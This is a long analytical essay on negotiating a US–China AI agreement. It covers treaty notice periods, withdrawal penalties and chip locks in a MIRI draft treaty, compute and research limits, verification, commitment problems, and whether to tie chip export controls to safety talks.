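A notice period protects the states that remain in a treaty. Suppose a government has secretly prepared everything for a forbidden training run, then gives N months' notice and obeys the treaty until the notice runs out. If the remaining states need R months to get ready and start when they receive the notice, the departing government gets a head start of R − N months, or none if N is at least R.

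| Notice (N) | Where it appears | Head start if R = 4 | Head start if R = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 month | 9 months |
| 4 months | Finke's proposal | None | 8 months |
| 6 months | ABM Treaty | None | 6 months |
| 12 months | MIRI draft | None | None |

A nine-month head start would be longer than the seven-month American lead over China that Finke assumes. R depends on what the treaty has made states give up. If the treaty caps training but lets data centres keep running existing models, a government might switch those centres to training within weeks. If it has made states dismantle or move their chips, R could be a year or more.

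The end of the ABM Treaty shows why AI may need longer notice than missiles did. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, wrote in a newspaper article reproduced by the Acronym Institute that work on interceptor silos in Alaska would begin two days after the withdrawal took effect. The United States had clearly prepared during the notice period, but it did not expect to finish the silos until 2004, so Russia had two more years to respond. A state with a data centre ready could begin a forbidden training run within hours of leaving an AI agreement.

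Finke instead asks how long a member that needs to leave can safely wait. In his scenario, an outsider that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. A member's notice should run out before the outsider is ready. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre will take 12 months, but the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took around four, so Finke recommends four months' notice. This would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed.

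The recommendation assumes that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. It would also need revising if construction became faster. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, partly because of disputed exits from other treaties.

These two aims can conflict. If an outsider can build in four months but a member needs twelve to respond to a rival's departure, no single notice period covers both. The agreement could require twelve months' notice for ordinary withdrawal and four when a joint body confirms that an outsider is catching up. Members could also agree to lift the limit for everyone at any time, since an outside threat would worry most of them. Relying on consent would not help if one member hoped to gain from the delay or was secretly helping the outsider.

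A notice period doesn't work if the departing state starts restricted activities before it ends. A government that has announced its departure has less reputation to protect, so inspectors should visit more often during the notice period.

### Making withdrawal expensive

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has much stricter terms. It has unlimited duration and includes the familiar clause that lets a state withdraw over extraordinary events, with twelve months' notice. During those months, the withdrawing state must help inspectors certify that it cannot build dangerous AI afterwards. It must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to approved control outside its territory, or make them permanently inoperable. The threshold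 for a large cluster is low, at more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent.

Members may also still take what the draft calls protective actions against a state that has left, if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. As a last resort, these actions may include sabotage and military strikes.

If superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, a state cannot be allowed to escape the prohibition by giving notice. But under the clause, a state that joined and then left would be worse off than if it had never joined. By Fearon's logic, governments would therefore bargain hard over the terms, and those unsure about the danger would stay out. The clause would also be hard to apply to the countries that matter most. If the United States or China were determined to leave, it would be unlikely to ship its chips abroad first, and the MIRI researchers acknowledge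 that sanctions did not stop North Korea.

They therefore mention some technical alternatives that the draft does not require. American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's chip clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. New chips could carry locks that stop them working unless several countries regularly give their approval. Or governments could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

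Such devices would let the supplier take back a chip after delivering it. They would also create a new danger, because a state that planned to break out would want to disable its rival's chips first, and a state that feared this might act before it was attacked. Locks that need several approvals seem safer than killswitches, because no government could switch everything off by itself, and the others would have some time to respond as approvals ran out. But both sides would have to trust the hardware, and each would have a strong motive to hide some chips that lacked it.

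### Which AI concessions can a state take back?

AI concessions differ greatly in how much a withdrawal would recover.

| Concession | What a state can take back | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a training run | It can resume from a saved copy of the model | The months it lost |
| Future chip sales | It can stop them | Chips already delivered, unless they carry locks |
| Access to a model on its own servers | It can cut users off | What users learned or copied from the answers |
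| Inspections and incident reports | It can stop future ones | What the other side already knows |
| Released model weights | Nothing | Every copy |
| Disclosed training or security methods | Nothing | The knowledge |
| Payments in instalments | It can stop the next one | Money already paid |

Even the pause is only partly reversible. A leading state that stops for six months while its rival secretly continues can start again, but it may have lost its lead for good. Each month of the pause is a separate concession, and by withdrawing, the state avoids only the concessions it hasn't yet made.

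Suppose one government delivers a batch of chips every quarter and the other pauses training for that quarter. If the exchange stops after a year, the first government has received four quarters of restraint, and the second has four batches of chips that will work for years. Each batch was a fair trade only if the supplier would have accepted it knowing that no further restraint would follow. A supplier that is counting on later quarters to make the trade fair should keep the chips at home and lease computing time instead.

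The concessions a state cannot take back are mostly information, and no withdrawal clause can protect a state that discloses it too early. A developer could still let examiners test a model on the developer's computers without releasing the weights, or describe its security methods only in outline until a final agreement is in force. If a treaty does require full disclosure of a training method, the disclosing side should receive something equally permanent at the same time, because it cannot take the method back to punish a partner that later stops cooperating.

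## How does bargaining over AI differ from bargaining over weapons?

American and Soviet negotiators limited weapons that their governments owned and that satellites could count. Limits on AI are harder to negotiate because private companies hold the models, and the quantities that inspectors can count do not track a model's abilities for long. Developers can also get around a limit on computing power by improving their algorithms, and the balance between the leading countries can shift within months. Arms negotiators faced milder versions of all these problems, but in AI they are serious enough to change which bargaining tactics work.

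### A compute limit needs other limits beside it

A developer can build a better model by using more computing power or finding better algorithms. If a treaty limits only computing power, the developer can shift its money and staff to algorithms. Computing power and algorithms are substitutes in production, whereas Spagnolo studied substitutes in a government's objectives.

The MIRI draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit slightly below the compute developers had used for models near the frontier in August 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to open their code and data to review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Smaller runs would need no permission. Because anyone can download many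 existing models, the draft would also limit further training of those models to 10²³ FLOP.

To support these limits, states would move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, where inspectors would check how the chips were being used. States would also ban research that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

Without the research ban, the compute limit would lose its effect within a few years. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, and today's figure is above the level at which Bilge would prohibit all training. Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller clusters, because after about two and a half years a single chip could do the work of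 today's 16. A breakthrough could shorten these times. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, provided about two years' worth of progress by itself.

If an agreement banned research but didn't limit compute, developers could train larger models with existing methods. Nobody could verify a compute limit without chip consolidation, since 10,000 H100s in an undeclared building would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. If inspectors could count chips but not check their use, an owner could train a forbidden model and claim the chips were answering customers' questions.

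Inspecting training runs also helps enforce the research ban. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. Such research is otherwise hard to detect, because a few people with ordinary computers could escape notice even though officials would interview AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.

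Algorithms may now be improving faster than the draft assumed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risk, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October 2026 the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out Anthropic's increased computing power as the cause. Its best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic using its own AI for research, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind this figure. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, one chip could do the work of 16 after about 15 months.

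OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* shows the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models falling much faster in 2026. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before developers adapt it to particular tasks. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, so a compute limit would have prevented some of it.

Naam objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate progress. Data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show that its ability to complete long, messy tasks has grown much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. If Naam is right, a compute limit would stay useful for longer, but it would still weaken every year.

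METR's finding also exposes a gap in the draft. The MIRI researchers judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much, so their draft lets people keep running them. A company could now obey every training limit and still use its existing models to search for better algorithms. To prevent that, inspectors would have to examine what people ask the models to do, which is more intrusive than checking whether chips are training.

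Weapons negotiators also had to deal with substitution. After the 1972 freeze on missile launchers, both superpowers put more warheads on each missile. In AI, a compute limit would at least slow the search for substitutes, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of computing power already leaves researchers at Chinese companies less free to try out ideas. A limit meant to last a year might therefore work without a research ban. The MIRI researchers want their limit to last for decades if necessary, so it would need one.

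Substitution limits which measures negotiators can agree on separately. They can agree on incident notification by itself because a warning about a dangerous system is useful whatever algorithms its developer uses. The MIRI researchers include AI hotlines among the steps governments could take today, but leave their proposed training limits until the fourth of six stages. They expect separate treaties to cover different parts of their plan, as happened with nuclear weapons. That would work if the parts that depend on each other took effect together. Negotiators could have each treaty take effect only if the others do, as they did with the two agreements of 1972.

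### What can inspectors count?

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the tonnage of battleships, which the signatories could measure. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage", that a model's parameter count does not reflect its abilities, and that a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it. The institute wants the United States to set up crisis channels with China but refuse binding limits, because a country that kept to the limits would fall behind one that cheated.

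The historical examples support only part of this argument. Tonnage was easy to count, but the naval treaty still collapsed because Japan openly withdrew. The Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention banning them, but that convention had no inspectors. This is a good reason to reject unverified promises, but it does not show whether inspectors could verify an AI treaty.

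The main proposals count chips and operations instead of parameters. New chips are fairly easy to trace because their production depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine that this production requires. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. At 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 chips use 70 megawatts before cooling. The MIRI researchers expect governments to find the largest clusters first, and those are the ones that could break the limit soonest.

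| H100 chips in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When governments would have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

This timetable comes from an appendix to the MIRI draft. The treaty text gives states only 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 chips, which looks too optimistic. Smuggling is another problem. The researchers estimate that China has already received between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s, and a hidden cluster of even 1,000 could break the limit in under two weeks.

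The R Street Institute is too pessimistic about counting but makes a good point about abilities. Shipbuilders also learned to do more with each ton, but they did not triple what a ton could do every year. Developers have also changed how they use their chips. Qian cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing power will fall from 67% in early 2024 to about 7% by late 2026, while the share for post-training, which refines a model afterwards, grows from 5% to 55%. A treaty that counted only pretraining, rather than both as the MIRI draft does, would now miss most of the training.

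OpenAI proposes measuring results rather than FLOP. Its measure is log-perplexity, the pretraining loss, and a lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics in 2026 scored about 0.76. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a score that none will go below until they have better ways to monitor AI. Such a limit would account for algorithmic improvements in pretraining, which a limit on FLOP does not.

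OpenAI acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare because developers use different test data, and that a model can become much better at reasoning without its score changing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart, because nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training. Rival governments would have a further problem, because their inspectors would need to run the other side's best model on text its developer had never seen. Perplexity is probably more useful to companies that want to coordinate than to states that suspect each other.

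Negotiators will have to keep revising the numerical limits in an AI agreement, whatever those limits count. Under the MIRI draft, the head of a technical body could change the thresholds immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either government could therefore demand something unrelated in return for approving each revision. Negotiators could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start on an automatic schedule of reductions and requiring both governments' approval to depart from it.

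### When today's weaker side may be stronger tomorrow

A country that expects to become stronger cannot easily convince others that it will honour today's terms. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon used this commitment problem to explain why a declining country may attack a rising one even though both would prefer a peaceful bargain. The rising country can offer generous terms and mean them, but nothing prevents it from demanding better ones later.

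In AI, the declining side's alternative to an agreement is to race while it is still ahead. Suppose leader A and follower B could agree to limit AI and share a benefit of 10 a year for two years. If they race in the first year instead, the winner gets all 20, racing reduces each side's payoff by 3, and A has an 80% chance of winning. Racing is worth 0.8 × 20 − 3 = 13 to A. B could match that by letting A have all 10 in the first year and 3 in the second.

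But suppose A's chance of winning falls to 40% by the second year. Racing for the remaining 10 would then be worth only 0.4 × 10 − 3 = 1 to A, so B could offer it 1 instead of the promised 3. A expects this and races in the first year, since an agreement would bring it only 11. B then gets 0.2 × 20 − 3 = 1, instead of the 7 it would have received under the terms it could not credibly promise.

If A's chance of winning fell only to 70%, B would have to offer it at least 4 in the second year, and A would accept the agreement. The political scientist Robert Powell similarly concluded in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that bargaining breaks down when power shifts quickly and by a large amount compared with what the two sides save by avoiding a conflict.

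Finke assumes a seven-month American lead, which matches the average gap since 2023 on Epoch AI's index of AI abilities. That gap ranged from four to 14 months. Estimates from 2026 vary with the method.

- The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*).
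- A Norwegian defence researcher put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot study in advance (Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*).
- On cybersecurity skills, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).
- Stanford's AI Index saw near parity in April, with a difference of 2.7% in performance (Caixin Global (2026)).
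- In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States had restricted the rental of chips in Asia and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

The US lead over China in December 2026 is probably six to nine months, and is more likely to grow than shrink in the near future. But expectations can change quickly. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July and ninth by September.

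If the American lead in AI is growing, China has reason to doubt that Washington will honour today's terms next year, and if the lead is shrinking, Washington has the same doubt about China. The two governments may disagree about whether the lead is growing or shrinking. If each expects to be stronger in a year, both will want to postpone the negotiations.

The commitment problem makes it risky to settle easy items now and leave the hard terms for later, because whichever side gains in the meantime can reopen the settled items. Negotiators can try to keep the balance from shifting while an agreement lasts, but whether a compute limit does this depends on its level. If the limit is above the compute needed to train the best existing models, the follower can catch up while the leader waits. If it is below that level, as in the MIRI draft, neither side is allowed to train a better model, and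 the leader keeps the advantage of its existing models. China would probably want compensation for accepting such a limit.

The MIRI draft also deals with later shifts in power. It would let the United States and China jointly limit the number of AI chips made each year and require both to approve any transfer of chip-making equipment. This is meant to stop a country from building a chip industry while a member and then leaving the agreement.

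Power may shift more slowly than American officials fear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian argues that China's main constraint is a shortage of advanced chips, which an American slowdown would not remove. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined.

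The example also assumes that winning is worth a great deal. If the danger of an accident raised the cost of racing from 3 to 7, racing would be worth only 9 to A. A would then accept an agreement that brought it 10 in the first year, even if it expected nothing in the second. A shifting balance does not always prevent a deal. The Soviet Union was catching up in missiles when the superpowers signed the 1972 agreements, although that shift took years and both sides could follow it by satellite.

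### Companies must carry out what governments promise

A government that negotiates over missiles can order its armed forces to scrap them. Private companies own the leading AI models and employ most of the people who know how to build them, so a government that accepts a compute limit is promising that its companies will obey it.

Governments can make a company stop offering an AI model. According to the Hindustan Times, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Anthropic's model Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and Anthropic switched off access for everyone.

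The MIRI researchers list older precedents for regulating companies under a treaty. The United States passed a law in 1998 to make its firms comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it amended the Clean Air Act after ratifying the Montreal Protocol. The American nuclear regulator also keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant. Regulating AI companies under a treaty would therefore be less unusual than it first appears.

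A harder problem is that a government may not know what AI its companies have. METR needed 11 weeks of unusual access to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing, and outsiders cannot see most of the evidence behind that estimate. A government with less information could accept a limit that one of its companies had already passed, or demand large concessions for a pause that the company was planning anyway. Its negotiators may lack the expertise to notice. The R Street Institute complains that Beijing sent diplomats without technical training to earlier talks, and that Washington has now put its Treasury secretary in charge.

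Companies can also create disputes that their governments did not intend. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from American models, according to The Korea Times. The technique, called distillation, uses one model's answers to train another. Several leading Chinese developers deny relying on it. If China promised to respect the security of American models, it would have to police its start-ups, and the United States would have to decide whether a start-up's breach justified punishing China.

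Researchers can also move abroad. The MIRI researchers estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Few seem to be leaving the United States for now. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A strict limit in only one country would give researchers there a new reason to leave, so a research ban needs the same rules on both sides.

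Before a government gives up something permanent, it should therefore ask the other side to pass the necessary laws and show that inspectors can enter its companies' data centres. Governments should also consider what their own companies are about to do. If American developers voluntarily adopted OpenAI's proposed limit, the world might be safer, but the US government could no longer offer the same restraint in exchange for a Chinese commitment.

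### Which commitments can states agree on separately?

The table covers the seven commitments that recur in AI proposals and adds the research restrictions from the MIRI draft.

| Commitment | Can states agree on it separately? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Yes | A warning is useful whatever other rules apply |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | It does not depend on limits to AI development, though outsiders can hardly check it |
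| Security of model weights | Mostly | Each state benefits from guarding its own models, but rivals can still copy abilities through distillation |
| Pre-release testing | Only in a mild form | States can compare methods freely, but foreign examiners who look inside a model need strict security rules |
| Chip monitoring | As preparation | It restrains nobody without a compute limit, but inspectors need it before a limit can start |
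| Compute limit | No | It needs chip monitoring and checks on chip use, and a lasting limit also needs research restrictions |
| Research restrictions | No | Developers could train larger models with existing methods, and inspectors would lose a way to detect forbidden research |
| Sharing of benefits | Depends on the benefit | States can share money or health tools separately, but shared chips need monitoring |

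## Should AI safety talks be tied to chips and trade?

In a chips-for-safety deal, the United States would ease its export controls on AI chips and China would accept AI safety commitments. Chinese officials sought such a link in 2024, and the American government refused. Since then the two governments have agreed on several small AI measures that leave out chips. None limits what developers in either country may build, so nobody yet knows whether China would accept such a limit without getting something in return.

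### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States began restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese leaders regularly asked it to stop. In May 2024 the two governments held their first official talks on AI, in Geneva. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recounts that the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Former Biden administration officials have since said that China tied progress on safety to removing the chip controls, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). The former officials had a reason to blame China for talks that achieved little, but China's choice of delegates fits their account.

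Six months later, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They could have tied this statement to many disputes. At the same meeting, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure and about Americans detained in China, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. Each thought human control was a good idea anyway, so the governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

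President Trump's administration tightened the chip controls early in its term, then relaxed them. In October 2025 the United States and China agreed at Busan, South Korea, to pause their escalating tariffs and export controls. In December the administration approved exports of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip.

After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases and Chinese promises on rare earths, but does not mention AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Wraps China Visit* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the countries would "set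 up a protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer told an interviewer that the meeting had not covered chip controls, according to The Standard's *Chip export controls not major topic in China talks*.

The AI dialogue held its first meeting in September, when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents. Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and this time both governments published the result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the dialogue and the incident channel seventh, after drug enforcement and before an item on two giant pandas. The White House statement, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), used almost the same wording but called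 the technology "super intelligence".

Greer said that nobody had raised export controls in the New York talks, and that the American side had taken national-security controls "off the table" in the trade talks. His statements show what Washington was willing to discuss, not whether China still cared about the controls. In the week of the visit, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) described looser chip controls as one of Xi's main requests.

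The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the chip controls, including those on data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The leaders still reached an understanding about human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent described on television the next day. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's account and a vaguer one from Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

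| Meeting | Published by both governments | Described by one side, or only in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Nothing on AI | China announced a dialogue; Bessent spoke of a protocol on nonstate actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Trump said the US would not slow down |
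| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No agreed text on military AI | Bessent described an understanding that humans must be involved in major military operations |

China's Commerce Ministry complained that the new chip rules violated the leaders' understandings, and it threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. On 4 December a Chinese spokesman warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

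### The case for keeping chips out of the talks

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) rejects trading chips for safety and considers a grand bargain neither realistic nor desirable. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, wants talks confined to the most extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. The United States and China could compare how they organise red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They would not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts that extract sensitive data.

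Singer says little about why trading chips for safety cooperation would be bad. One possible reason, drawn from the case for narrow talks, is that the United States does not need to offer chips. A model built in either country can cause a disaster in both, and Chinese developers have begun to take this seriously. Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. If Chinese officials now want to prevent the same disasters, the United States would be giving up chips for something China has its own reasons to do.

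MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, would remove bargaining altogether. Government experts from the United States and China would meet regularly to exchange test methods and safeguards, and neither side would owe the other anything for what it learned. China could not ask for chips, and the United States could not use the talks to press China to stop releasing models that anyone can download. Chinese companies rely on such models to spread their technology, so Beijing would see the pressure as an attempt to hold its industry back. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone discussion of red lines and release restrictions until the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

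Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks because its own security requires it, regardless of what the other does. Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that talks would still help each side borrow the other's methods and learn whether the other understands the dangers. Without that knowledge, leaders tend to assume that their rival is ignoring safety in order to win. Sheehan would share even techniques that make a rival's models slightly more capable, such as one that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

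Sheehan also gives the best argument against offering concessions in exchange for safety commitments. Making AI safe is an open research problem that takes sustained effort, and a government that works on it half-heartedly as a favour to another country will not do it well. A state that tests its models only to keep its chip supply can run the agreed tests and ignore the results, leaving the United States with only formal compliance in return for its concessions.

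Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, is more willing to bargain within the safety talks, but not over chips. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, he thinks the talks should aim for agreements that constrain Chinese AI development somewhat in return for "modest constraints" on American abilities. At the same time, he wants to tighten export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and he does not think this would rule out cooperation on safety.

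Dodge and Hochberg, of the National Institute for Public Policy, expect China to cheat. The harm would depend on the deal. If two governments only compare testing methods, neither makes many commitments it could break. If they agree on McGuire's constraints, cheating could give China a temporary lead. Cheating would do the most damage under a chips-for-safety deal, because China could use US-supplied chips for a secret training run. Officials in Beijing have the same doubt about Washington, which they already accuse of breaking the trade truce.

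### The case for a wider bargain

China's position in Geneva was that AI safety and chip controls belong in the same negotiation. Chinese leaders have since put it more gently. At the White House in September, Xi said China and the United States should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’: China outlines takeaways from Xi-Trump's Washington summit*. Foreign Minister Wang Yi also warned against a defensive posture. Pakistan, a founding member of the AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

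These statements reflect a real grievance. If a country already has fewer chips because of its rival's controls, a joint limit on training would be a second restriction from the same source. The country has good reason to suspect that the rival's concern for safety is another way to keep it behind. Easing the controls would be a believable sign that this is not the United States' aim, because the United States would be giving something up.

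Bargaining theory adds two more arguments. Chips and compute limits are related in substance, so a deal that covers both can be worth more than two separate deals. The United States restricts chips mainly because China could use them to train more powerful models. If inspectors could verify that no Chinese data centre was training above an agreed limit, selling China the same chips would be less dangerous for the United States. American suppliers could also require buyers to report where the chips were, which would help curb smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress on 3 December that he believes smuggling is happening.

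The other argument for linkage is that it would make an agreement easier to enforce. The United States could answer a Chinese violation by stopping deliveries of chips or computing time, whereas under a purely parallel approach it could only complain or reduce its own safety efforts.

Sheehan's objection applies more strongly to some safety commitments than to others. Trading chips for better testing is a poor deal because incentives can't make research sincere. Trading computing power for a verified training limit might work, because a limit doesn't require sincerity and inspectors can look for forbidden training runs. Critics of chips-for-safety deals mostly have the first kind in mind, probably because the second would require inspections that neither government has offered.

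The wider bargain is also politically difficult, because neither the US nor the Chinese government can easily present a chip deal as a success at home. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group quoted in The Korea Times, notes that powerful groups in the United States want tighter controls, while powerful groups in China want self-reliance.

### Would China accept costly limits without being paid?

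The measures the two governments have agreed so far demand little of either. A dialogue commits nobody to a result, and an incident channel helps the country that receives the warning without restricting the country that sends it. The agreements of 2024 to 2026 support the view that small measures do better when they are not tied to other issues, but they cannot show that the same is true of large ones.

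As an invented example, suppose the United States and China are each considering limits on their AI training. Restraint by either country benefits each of them by 4, because it makes an accident less likely. The burden of restraint is 6 for the United States and 9 for China, because a limit would make it harder for China to catch up.

| Who accepts the limit? | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
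| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| United States only | 4 − 6 = −2 | +4 |
| China only | +4 | 4 − 9 = −5 |
| Both | 8 − 6 = +2 | 8 − 9 = −1 |
| Both, and the US adds a benefit that costs it 1 and is worth 2 to China | +1 | +1 |

Parallel action produces no limit here, because each country would lose by restraining itself whatever the other does. Sheehan accepts that the approach might not be enough. A reciprocal limit of the kind McGuire wants also fails, though only narrowly, because China's payoff is 1 too low for it to agree. The United States therefore has to add something worth more than 1 to China while giving up less than 2 itself.

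Chips could fill this gap, but so could other concessions, such as tariff cuts. In September the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, with no AI commitment attached. Because tariff cuts don't help anyone train a model, they would be a safer way than chips to fill a small gap, provided that Chinese leaders cared enough about them.

China's view of the danger may also change. If it came to value each country's restraint at 5 instead of 4, the joint limit would be worth 10 − 9 = 1 to it, and it would sign without being offered anything more. This is a strong reason to begin with Singer's narrow talks, because officials who have compared test results may want a limit they would earlier have refused. The United States would also learn whether it still had to offer anything.

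Some evidence suggests that China will restrict AI for its own purposes. According to Gulf News, the government has proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking. Sheehan says China already requires developers to register and test many models. But these rules mostly protect the state's secrets and its control over information, and they do not stop a Chinese company from training a model as powerful as OpenAI's.

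Restrictions on downloadable models would be harder to agree on. American officials might want China to stop releasing the weights of its most dangerous models. China would then give up one of its main advantages abroad, while the United States has no such rule for its own companies. It is hard to see why China would agree to this in an exchange of best practices. MacCarthy and Schonander would not ask it to, and they reject trading better chips for such restrictions. Their approach protects the talks by mostly excluding one of the most serious risks.

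The bigger obstacle at present is the American position. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and put its lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the United States will not limit itself, only the third row of the table remains, and China would need a benefit worth more than 5 instead of more than 1. An offer that large would probably have to include the best chips, the concession American critics fear most.

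Beijing may also think Washington should be the one making concessions. Before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese officials who believe this will wait for a better offer from Washington.

### Would selling chips use up the American lead?

The controls clearly hurt Chinese developers. In The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026), Bob Chen, a Shanghai venture capitalist, described the combined effect of November's rules and American measures against copying as a short-term "total lockdown". Zhang Yi, founder of the research firm iiMedia, expected acute pressure on training large language models. Companies that only build AI into their products have noticed little so far.

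The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. As a rough estimate, if enforcement stopped both and nothing replaced them, China would have about 60% of the forecast computing power. Allowing rentals again would raise that to about 93%, an increase of more than half.

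At the threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that the MIRI researchers cite, such an increase is worth nearly five months of progress. This conversion is rough because companies also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. But the American lead is perhaps six to nine months, so five months is a lot to concede for a promise to run safety tests.

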